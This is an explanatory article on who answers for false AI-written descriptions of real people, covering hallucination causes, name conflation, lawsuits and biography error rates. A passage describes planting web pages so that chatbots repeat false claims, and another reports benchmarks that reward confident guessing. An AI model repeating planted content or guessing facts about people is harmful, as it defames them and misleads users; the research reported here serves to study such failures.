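# Accountability when AI systems write public descriptions of people who never consented

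## What is an AI-written description of a person, and who could answer for it?

An AI-written description of a person is text that a language model generates about who a real, identifiable person is, what they have done or what they think. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to compose new text. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies have since built similar models into search engines, reference sites and office software. People now ask these models questions they once put to a search engine or a colleague. Some of those questions are about a particular person, such as a job applicant, a surgeon or the hydrologist who wrote the report on the local dam. The subject of the description has usually not agreed to it and may never learn that it exists.

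Take an invented hydrologist, Nora Velting, and an invented profile of her:

> Nora Velting is a hydrologist who has studied the Tessel Dam since 2014. In 2021 a court fined her for falsifying water samples. She believes that governments should demolish all large dams.

Suppose the sentence about the Tessel Dam is true. The fine is real too, but the court imposed it on a laboratory technician of the same name in another country. The profile contains a conflation, an error that merges true facts about two people into one description. The profile's last sentence is an attribution, a statement that a person wrote, said, did or believes something. It is false because Velting's paper recommended demolishing one dam.

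### Four forms

Those sentences could reach readers in four forms, which differ in how long the text lasts and in who sees it.

A manager who is thinking of hiring Velting asks a chatbot about her. Unless the manager keeps or repeats the answer, Velting won't see it, and probably nobody else will either. She could ask the same question herself. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whose case became a data protection complaint, did this and found that ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons. But the chatbot would generate a new answer for Velting rather than show her the one the manager read.

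A search summary has a bigger audience but lasts hardly any longer. Google generates its version, the AI Overview, in response to a query and shows it above the ordinary search results. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the summaries appear where Google's systems rate them as especially helpful. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, although they can filter the results down to plain links after searching. The page also warns that "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes." Everyone who looks up Velting may see a summary of her, but not necessarily the same one.

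A standing page, such as an encyclopedia entry or a directory profile, has an address where everyone reads the same text until the publisher changes it. In the meantime, search engines and other AI systems may draw on it. It is also the only form that a subject can confidently find, copy and complain about. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, could describe the errors about himself because he could read them. Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, had credited him with another Bill Adair's 19 years in minor league baseball.

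An attribution inside a longer text is the hardest kind of description to notice. An AI-written briefing on dam safety might mention Velting once, on page nine, as a scientist who wants every large dam demolished. Neither the readers, who are probably officials, nor whoever commissioned the briefing would think of it as a description of her. The claim lasts as long as the briefing, and longer if somebody cites it.

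Text also moves between these forms. The manager can paste the chatbot's answer into a public profile, and a search engine can then summarise the profile.

### Hallucination and retrieval

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Some researchers dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it is still widely used. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and in a biography much of the harm comes from that plausibility. They asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, one from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, another from Harvard in 2005 and the third from MIT in 2007, but every title and year was wrong. A reader who saw only one of these answers would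 have had little reason to doubt it. The paper notes that other researchers define hallucination more broadly, as output that nothing in the training data or the prompt supports. By that definition, even a correct guess at Velting's birthday is a hallucination.

Without outside help, a model composes its answer from its parameters, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. With retrieval, the system first looks up documents that match the question, and the model uses them to generate its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) reported that this combination produced more specific and more factual text than a leading model that used its parameters alone. Google's AI Overviews work similarly. According to the company's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), they combine a customised Gemini model with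 Google's ranking systems to base summaries on top web results. Google maintains that its summaries therefore generally avoid the hallucinations of other products, but concedes that they can misread a web page or miss its context, and that uncommon searches may turn up few good pages. Both concessions matter to Velting, because most private individuals' names are uncommon searches, and a retrieval system could find the accurate news report of the fine and attach it to the wrong woman.

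### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. Its staff know roughly how often the model errs on tests and, at least in outline, what text it was trained on, but they have never heard of Nora Velting. They can retrain the model or block its output for particular names, but they cannot delete the sentence about the fine, because the model contains only numbers, which may or may not produce that sentence.

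The publisher is whoever puts the text before readers, such as a search engine, a chatbot service, a website, or an individual with a blog. Google is both the developer and the publisher of AI Overviews. A small directory site that uses someone else's model is only a publisher. Its owner can quickly delete the page on Velting but can't change the model, which may produce the same mistake on another site.

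The user who types the prompt could also answer for the description, since the user chooses the wording, which can steer the answer, and is sometimes the only person who sees it. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's account of the early cases, centres on *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American lawsuit. It began with a journalist, Frederick Riehl, who asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal case. The output included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl did not republish the claim, but he would have become a publisher himself if he had printed it.

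In Velting's case, the people who wrote the sources include the court reporter who accurately covered the technician's fine. Source writers can correct their own articles, but they do not choose which articles a system retrieves or which person the output links those articles to, and they will rarely hear about it.

Velting knows at once that no court ever fined her. She is a less reliable witness on other points, such as how much her paper influenced the debate or why she left a job. She can change almost nothing directly, but she can give notice, which means telling the publisher or developer that a particular statement is false, and hope that somebody acts on it. For an AI Overview, one way to do this is the "Bad overview" button that Google offers every searcher.

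The person described knows the sentence is false but has to rely on others to delete it. They usually don't know it is false until she tells them. Even then they have only her word, and they will get similar letters from people whose fines were real.

### Three duties

Holding somebody accountable for an AI-written profile can mean asking them to explain where a statement came from, to correct it, or to compensate for the harm it caused. A company can do one of these without doing the others.

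Velting would first want to know why the profile mentions a fine. A newspaper could answer from the reporter's notes, but if a model works from its parameters alone, there may be nothing to consult. In 2020, Lewis and Perez listed provenance, the tracing of an output to its source, as an open research problem. Retrieval helps because the system can display links, but a link shows only which page the system displayed, and that page may not support the claim. James Keene, who is suing Google for defamation, alleges that one of its answers cited Wikipedia for a life sentence that the article did not mention (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

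How a description can be corrected depends on the form it takes. On a standing page, the publisher can replace a sentence, and every later reader sees the new one. A chatbot's answer has already reached the manager by the time Velting hears of it, if she ever does. Correcting it could mean telling the manager or making sure the next person to ask gets a better answer. Developers and publishers can at least try to fix the description for future readers. Telling the manager requires a record of who saw the answer and somebody willing to use it.

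Compensation concerns harm that has already happened. If the manager hired someone else because of the fine, removing it from Velting's profile does not give her the job. Somebody would have to pay her, and it is not obvious who. When a chatbot produces a false statement in reply to a prompt, Benesch asks whether the publisher is the platform, the user who typed the query, or no one. The firm also advises claimants to document that other people saw the statement, believed it and acted on it. That is hard to do when the answer appeared once on a stranger's screen.

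### Consent and accuracy

Asking Velting beforehand might have caught the error about the fine, but it would not have solved all these problems, because consent and accuracy are separate matters. If the fine had been hers, the sentence would have been true and she would have wanted it removed, but a town that relied on her water samples would have had good reason to read it. She might also approve a profile that credits her with discovering the dam's defect when a junior colleague found it. She would then have consented to a false statement, and nobody would have asked the colleague.

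A confirmation is the subject's own statement that a description is accurate. It is good evidence about some points in the text and weak evidence about others, but it is not permission to publish. Velting could confirm every fact in a profile and still object to its existence, or give permission without reading it.

An accurate description can still dissatisfy its subject. Adair, for example, finds no errors in his own Wikipedia entry, but he thinks it highlights trivial events, underplays larger ones and lacks any criticism of his work. He has left it alone because, as he understands it, Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy prohibits people from editing their own biographies.

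Wikipedia's policy follows an old tradition. In most democracies, biographers and journalists may write about living people without asking them, and often do so against their wishes. If they needed consent, a politician could block a report of his own bribery, and the public record would contain only what people were willing to let others read about them. The facts of a person's life also don't belong to that person alone. The story of the Tessel Dam belongs to Velting, her colleagues and the town.

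Privacy law limits this freedom by protecting some true facts, such as those in medical records, and defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements that damage their reputation. Professional habits also protect people. A reporter signs the article, an editor reads it, and one of them will often call the subject before it runs, to get comment rather than permission. The subject can then catch a mistake or answer an accusation before publication.

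### What changes when a machine writes

The case for writing about people without their consent depends on those habits, which do not carry over to a language model. Part of the problem is volume. In *I/O 2026*, his address as Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026) put the monthly users of AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives that company 1.2 billion weekly users. These are counts of users, and most of their queries presumably aren't about people, but even a very small share would produce far more descriptions than any newsroom could check by telephone. The number of permanent pages has also grown. In *grokipedia*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Moody quote a count of 5.9 million pages in Grokipedia's site map, by no means all of them about people.

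An AI-written profile also has no author who knows the facts. A reporter who wrongly attributed the technician's fine to Velting could at least say what she had relied on, and she might well have wondered how a hydrologist who spent 2021 at the Tessel Dam came to be in a foreign court. In an automated service, quite possibly nobody at the developer or the publisher read the profile before the public did. That is a practical problem for anyone who wants an explanation, and a legal one, because claims over false statements often depend on what somebody knew, or ought to have known, at the time.

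A chatbot's description of a person can also change each time someone asks. Kalai and colleagues asked a single model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Retrieval does not remove the variation. Google acknowledges that AI Mode, its conversational search feature, may respond differently to similar questions in different wording, and that AI Mode and AI Overviews will probably give different responses to the same query. A newspaper article is a single text that its subject can read, dispute or sue over. If a conscientious company sent Velting a chatbot's answer for her approval, she would be approving only that answer, and the next manager to ask about her might read a different one.

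## Why do AI systems make false statements about real people?

A model that gives three different birthdays for Adam Kalai has probably not learned the date but produces one anyway. Missing facts explain many false statements about people. The statement about Velting's fine has a different cause, since the fine was real but happened to someone else. Retrieval should help with both problems, but it introduces errors of its own.

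### Facts without a pattern

Language models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. But nobody could work out Velting's birthday from her name, nationality or career, so a model can reproduce it reliably only if the training text contained it. The same is true of the title of her dissertation and whether a court ever fined her.

Kalai and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume that the text contains no errors, so any falsehoods must come from the learning itself. They compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in the test are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors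 chosen at random.

A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Velting has one true birthday and 364 false ones. Mark a date as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364, and as an error otherwise. Now suppose the model gives a false date more than that. It fails the test on that date, and it will also generate the date more than once in every 364 answers. But false dates fill only half of the test, so this one makes up just 1/728 of it. The model therefore generates the falsehood at least twice as often as the test contains it. If the model instead gives the true date too little probability, the remainder has to go to other dates, and all of those are false. Adding up the two cases gives the paper's result:

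> error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often statements that the model rates above the threshold appear in the training text and how often they appear in the model's output. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. If Velting's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100%, about the same as guessing one date out of 365.

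How often a model faces questions it can't answer from its training text depends on how many facts that text left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. If many of the species on a birdwatcher's list appear there only once, there are probably many more that she has not seen. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this minimum, which would leave about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples. Models have little difficulty with Einstein's birthday because it appears in so many documents, but a hydrologist's might appear only once, in her obituary.

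The theorem's lower bound on false statements applies to a calibrated model that has only been through pretraining. It does not make false statements inevitable in a finished product, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. However, real training text contains errors that a model can repeat, while the theorem assumes text without errors. Text about a person's experience with one chatbot can also affect how other chatbots describe that person. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts what happened to Kevin Roose, a journalist who wrote about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. AI researchers think it likely that discussion of the episode entered other models' training data. When someone later asked a chatbot about Roose, it produced several paragraphs on his failings and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

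### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and compare the results on standard tests called benchmarks. They could train it at this stage to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave an admission of ignorance no points, the same as a wrong answer, while the tenth gave partial credit at best. Under the scoring used by the nine, a guess at Velting's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and no risk of losing one.

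In a post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and gave no specific answer to 52%. A leaderboard that ranked the two by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many false statements.

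Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 60% confident of Velting's birthday, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6, and at 75% it is zero, the same as for abstaining. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule because they think a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence beside hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

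It is hard to choose the confidence threshold (t) above which a model should answer questions about people, because a false claim about a criminal conviction can do far more harm than a wrong birthday. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" accepts that penalties for errors would ideally reflect real harm, but considers this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Length is also a difficulty, because the paper's theorem treats a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If a profile makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%.

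The remedy also works only if the model is less confident when it lacks the fact, and sometimes it isn't. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, made with near-certainty. When these errors were about obscure subjects, the correct answer's first word (or part of a word) had a median rank of 42nd among Mistral's options and 16th among Qwen's. The correct answer was typically so far down the ranking that a more cautious model would probably not have mentioned it either.

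### People who share a name

AI systems can also make false statements by combining true facts about different people, which the law firm BCLP calls "libel-by-juxtaposition". Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran and aerospace educator who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that Jeffrey Leon Battle, who spells his first name differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of Americans who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft's search engine Bing generated a summary that began with the educator's career and continued with the other man's eighteen-year prison sentence. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* quotes a legal commentator who knew of no other site that connected the two men.

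Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023, but no court has decided whether the summary defamed him. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland held that he had agreed to private arbitration by accepting the terms of his Microsoft account, which he opened in 2003. The court put the lawsuit on hold.

A model can easily conflate people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belonged to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they retrieved five passages, which covered about two namesakes on average, and had a model use them to write a biography with citations. For "Dick Hanley", Llama-13b-chat described a man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with the death date of a figure in American football.

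The Hanley biography scored 100% for factual precision, the share of a text's smallest checkable claims that a chosen source supports. Wikipedia supported every claim, but the claims described two different men. Chiang and Lee therefore devised a stricter score, which requires all the claims a reader would take to be about one person to match that person's page. When human annotators applied it, Llama-13b-chat's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4% and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. ChatGPT did better because it usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake. These models are old, but checking claims one at a time can still miss this error. Anyone who checked Velting's profile that way would find a genuine court report of the fine.

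More recent tests suggest that context matters more than a model's skill with names. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models pairs of references to people in the medieval Mongol world and asked whether both meant the same person. In five pairs, different people had identical names, so no skill with names could distinguish them, and every model got all five wrong when given only the names. Adding source passages with dates, relatives and political setting largely fixed the problem, though a model sometimes abstained instead of saying the two people were different. Five pairs is a very small sample.

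The tool an AI system uses to look someone up may also omit a second person with the same name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) simulated a shop in which two customers had the same name and zip code. When the lookup tool returned only the first match, AI agents used the wrong customer's account in about one conversation in four. The only safe version of the tool withheld the account until the customer's street also matched. A system that looks up "Nora Velting" and receives only articles about the technician has much the same problem.

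AI systems may sometimes make false statements about a person because they confuse them with someone who has the same surname. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as a sex offender. According to the Canadian radio station CKOM, he told reporters that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. By then, the organiser of a concert planned for December 2025 had cancelled it. *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that the organiser later apologised for relying on "an AI-assisted search".

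### Failures of retrieval

Retrieval helps most when a system would otherwise guess at a recorded fact. If an accurate page gives Velting's date of birth, a system that finds the page doesn't have to guess it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a test on rivers, natural disasters and cars, found that Wikipedia search results made two smaller models more accurate about obscure subjects. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing decisive, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. A system with retrieval can also still conflate two people with the same name, and retrieval can create the opportunity by putting both people's pages into the same prompt.

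It also adds errors that a model working from its parameters alone could not make. One is citing a real page for a claim that does not appear there, as alleged in Keene's complaint against Google. A milder error is exaggerating what is on the page. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes two cases in which the plaintiffs allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. Newspapers have often faced the same complaint.

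The system may also rely on a page that is unsuitable for identifying someone. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how AI search agents fail, includes a task in which an agent had to identify a person from clues about an economics degree, online abuse and a wealthy father-in-law. The agent named the wrong man because it based its identification on a crossword-answer site's page for a clue about a South Sudanese person's last name.

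A chatbot's copy of a page can also be out of date. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed unique markers on test websites and then questioned 18 chatbots about those sites. The markers showed that chatbots can answer from stored copies, so a false sentence may still appear in answers after its publisher has deleted it.

Finally, someone can publish false information that AI systems then repeat. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with her own article, but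 the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support online, partly because his BBC article repeated it to say it was false.

Germain's successful stunt and his rival's failed one are single cases, so they reveal little about how often planting works. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) report a controlled experiment on data voids, searches for which little or no reliable content exists. They invented 56 harmless false claims, published one web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that used its content included any warning or hedge. Sceptically worded questions led to more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out.

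Whether a planted page appeared in answers depended mostly on its site. Pages on an established site, or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, appeared in 42% of answers, while pages on new sites that nobody had submitted never appeared. Claims tied to a recent news event were the most likely to reach the answers. Loaded questions about conspiracies were the least likely to bring up the planted page, possibly because they triggered safeguards. The claims were about invented topics rather than people, but a search for a private person's name is often close to a data void, and strangers are most likely to search for that name when the person has just been in the news.

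### People with a small public record

The theory of rare facts predicts that models will make more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, and most recent tests support this. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper mainly about copyright, used Llama 3.1 70B to generate biographies of people grouped by how often they are mentioned. Factual precision levelled off substantially lower for people mentioned rarely or very rarely than for those mentioned frequently. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the well-known rivers, disasters and cars in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the obscure ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), 5% of answers about the least popular subjects were correct, compared with 52% for the most popular.

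Models don't always make more errors about obscure people. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted subjects by popularity, measured as the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose with popularity, from 0.37 to 0.48, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.69 to 0.62, even though it recalled more of the facts about popular subjects. GPT-5.4 may make more claims when it has more material, and so make more mistakes. *SpanUQ* (2026), which measured uncertainty rather than error, also gave a mixed result for biographies. Average uncertainty was three times as high for obscure people as for famous ones in the raw data, but about the same in a balanced sample. Several models do worse on obscure people, but how much worse depends on the model and on how researchers choose their subjects.

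One kind of error is more common for famous people. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, errors that drew on a real association with the subject rose from 1% of answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular. These errors are harder to spot because part of the answer looks familiar.

Evidence is mixed on whether models make errors by substituting a famous name for an obscure one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models named the wrong thing, it was more popular than the right one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, as when a model credits a film to a better-known director. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate, and found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. With one version of Claude, the error rate fell from 34% to 17%. The paper attributes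 the errors to specific associations between a person and an institution, award, role or field. Such an association could explain the last sentence of Velting's profile. If the training text often links scientists who criticise a dam with campaigns against all dams, a model could link her to such a campaign.

Retrieval gives the most help to people who already have good pages about them, even though it ought to narrow the gap between obscure and famous people, since a single good page can supply what the model lacks. To counter a false claim about a celebrity, a system can find hundreds of accurate articles, while for Velting it might find a staff profile and a technical report. She could set up a website to state the facts, but it would start out unsubmitted to Google, and in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, no unsubmitted page had appeared in an answer 25 days after launch.

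## How often are AI descriptions of people wrong?

Published error rates for AI-written biographies range from about 1% of claims to more than 40%. Newer models make fewer errors than older ones, but the rates also vary because researchers count errors differently and check claims against different sources.

### Scoring a biography

The usual way to measure errors in an AI-written biography is to split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and check each one against a source. Min and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with a test called FActScore. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the test has a language model write biographies of 183 people drawn from Wikidata and checks them against English Wikipedia. The score measures each biography's factual precision.

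Nora Velting's profile contains seven atomic claims, by one count. The first three are that she is a hydrologist, that she has studied the Tessel Dam, and that she began in 2014. The next three are that a court fined her, that this happened in 2021, and that the offence was falsifying water samples. The last is that she wants governments to demolish all large dams. A checker with good sources would accept the three claims about her work and reject the other four, for a precision of 3/7, or 43%. A checker who counted the fine as a single claim would get 3/5, or 60%, for the same profile.

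Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims they checked from ChatGPT. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Treating the other 42% as errors overstates how often ChatGPT was wrong, because true claims that Wikipedia omits were counted as unsupported.

The score can depend heavily on the source used to check the claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biographies first against the web and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia as the source, precision fell by about twenty points for the training methods that produced long answers, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Two methods that scored below the original model on the web check scored above it on the Wikipedia check. The 58% from 2023 is therefore not directly comparable with newer scores that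 rely on web searches.

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model do it. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested one such grader on 109 claims from eight English biographies. Two people with web access agreed with each other on 88% of the claims, while the model's verdicts matched theirs on 76%. With that much disagreement, a reported error rate of 1% is not exact.

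A model can also raise its precision without writing better biographies. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a model trained to score well wrote a biography of the singer Mindy Smith that included a list of song titles, and the scoring software counted the bare titles as supported claims. Another method achieved the highest precision in the comparison but made very few claims. A profile that reported a hydrologist's arrest but omitted her acquittal could also have perfect precision. *Beyond Precision* argues for also measuring what a text leaves out and giving important facts more weight.

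### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has a test made up of questions about people, PersonQA. In April 2025, it published results for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, in their system card, a report on safety tests. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. The increase attracted a lot of press coverage, partly because o3 was more capable than o1 in most respects.

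OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, including more accurate ones and more inaccurate ones. This fits the accuracy scores, since o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and o1 only 47%. If the accuracy and error rates are both shares of all the questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The smaller o4-mini answered only 36% correctly, which OpenAI attributed to its more limited knowledge of the world. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the table in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, could find no further details of the test. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how well known the people in the questions are or how serious the wrong answers were.

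PersonQA does not appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out that August. The company instead used the biography questions from FActScore with a different way of checking the answers. The model o3 listed the factual claims in each biography, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The card's charts give these error rates per claim:

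| Model | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.1% | 37.7% |

Browsing removed about three quarters or more of the errors for every model in the table. But FActScore's subjects, whom the card describes as "notable individuals", all have enough of a public record for a search to find something.

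Models also made more errors in biographies than in the other material. In OpenAI's chart for models without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims about general concepts and 3.7% of claims in biographies. For o4-mini, the rates were 2.3% and 37.7%. A model that rarely hallucinates in general can therefore still do so often when describing people. The newer model was not always more accurate. Among the faster models that answer without extended reasoning, gpt-5-main got 6.9% of biographical claims wrong, compared with 5.6% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

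These are a developer's measurements of its own products, and one of the tested models was the grader. OpenAI compared a similar grader with human judges, but on ordinary ChatGPT conversations rather than biographies. The grader and the judges agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors the judges had missed.

A year later, OpenAI reported nothing comparable in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August 2026 update to ChatGPT. The card's hallucination section uses three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual questions, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced. Some of the conversations may well mention people, but the card has no separate figure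 for them. It also states that the prompts were chosen for their difficulty and that the rates do not show how common errors are in normal use.

### Biographies checked against known facts

A larger test of Google's models on biographies produced no published error rate. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write biographies of 524 computer scientists. They checked whether each biography was consistent with a set of facts about that person, and took the majority vote of five separate Gemini 2.5 Pro judgments as the correct answer.

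The researchers wanted to know how cheaply they could estimate the share of biographies consistent with the reference facts they were paired with, using a few expensive judgments and many cheap ones. They report how accurate the estimates were but not the share itself. In one example, the biography gave 1945 as the year the mathematician Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs, while the reference fact gave 1946. Gemini marked the pair inconsistent, and the one-year discrepancy counted as much as any other mistake.

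The names and facts come from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which several copies of a model compared their answers and revised them. One of its sample biographies, from the second round of debate, credits Stephen Bourne with creating both the Bourne shell and the Bourne-Again shell, two programs for typing commands to a computer. He wrote only the Bourne shell. Brian Fox wrote the Bourne-Again shell, whose name is a pun on Bourne's. A test that starts from a list of known facts will catch this error only if the list includes who wrote the second program. FActScore instead starts from the biography and checks each claim against a source, so it at least examines every claim.

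People can check their own biographies more thoroughly than any outsider can. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus reports that he had about 30 models write his biography and then marked the answers. He is not widely known. He knows of nobody else with his name, so the models were unlikely to confuse him with someone else.

Thirteen models made no errors about Monperrus, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four, Kimi K2 eight and Grok 4 nine. Many of the errors were in basic CV details, such as the wrong university or the wrong year for his doctorate. Three models falsely credited him with a grant from the European Research Council, a major funder of science. Although the claim is flattering, a colleague who read it might suspect him of making it up.

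The error counts aren't adjusted for length, and the longest biography was about eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest came from gpt-5-nano, one of the models with no errors. Monperrus also used only one prompt, so his ranking is better evidence of how much results vary than of which model is safest for anyone else. Still, it is encouraging that several models described a fairly obscure person with no mistakes that he could find.

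*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examined a far more demanding kind of text, a gift book about the life of the author Heather Renze, with a first-person entry for each of 366 days. Renze drafted it in 2025 with AI models, mainly through ChatGPT. As far as the surviving logs show, the models received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. An AI auditor later compared the central anecdote in each entry with her two memoirs, her other writing, transcripts of her talks and similar material.

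Of the 366 anecdotes, the records corroborated 12 and contradicted 19 (5.2%). The other 335 were unproven. Most of those placed an unsupported scene in a real setting, such as a company where Renze had worked. The contradicted anecdotes mentioned children she does not have and a speech she never gave at a conference in Antarctica. Almost all the corroborated ones were facts about her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years.

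Renze's main result is that 96.7% of the entries failed verification. This figure combines contradicted and unproven anecdotes, and she is careful not to call it a rate of falsehood, because many real events leave no record. The audit is also limited because it covers one person and AI systems assigned the verdicts. When two other AI raters each checked 60 entries, they agreed with the original auditor on whether an anecdote was corroborated in 95% and 98% of cases, but they often disagreed about the finer categories. Renze ruled on a few points herself, and one ruling reversed the auditor, which had treated true details of her education as false.

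She then repeated the experiment on 60 of the days with newer models. Given the original inputs, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any anecdotes that the raters could corroborate. When she also gave GPT-5.4 relevant excerpts from her records and told it to use only corroborated material, the raters could corroborate 10 of the 60 anecdotes, leaving 83.3% uncorroborated.

These figures aren't comparable to the 1% in OpenAI's chart, because asking for 366 personal anecdotes with almost no facts to base them on is close to asking for fiction. But people do ask chatbots for colourful profiles, and the audit suggests that newer models will still invent details when they lack facts. Someone who knew that Renze had worked at Evernote might find an invented scene there quite convincing.

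### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that attributed another man's baseball career to Bill Adair, publishes descriptions of people that anyone can read. Elon Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. It opened with 885,279 entries, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia.

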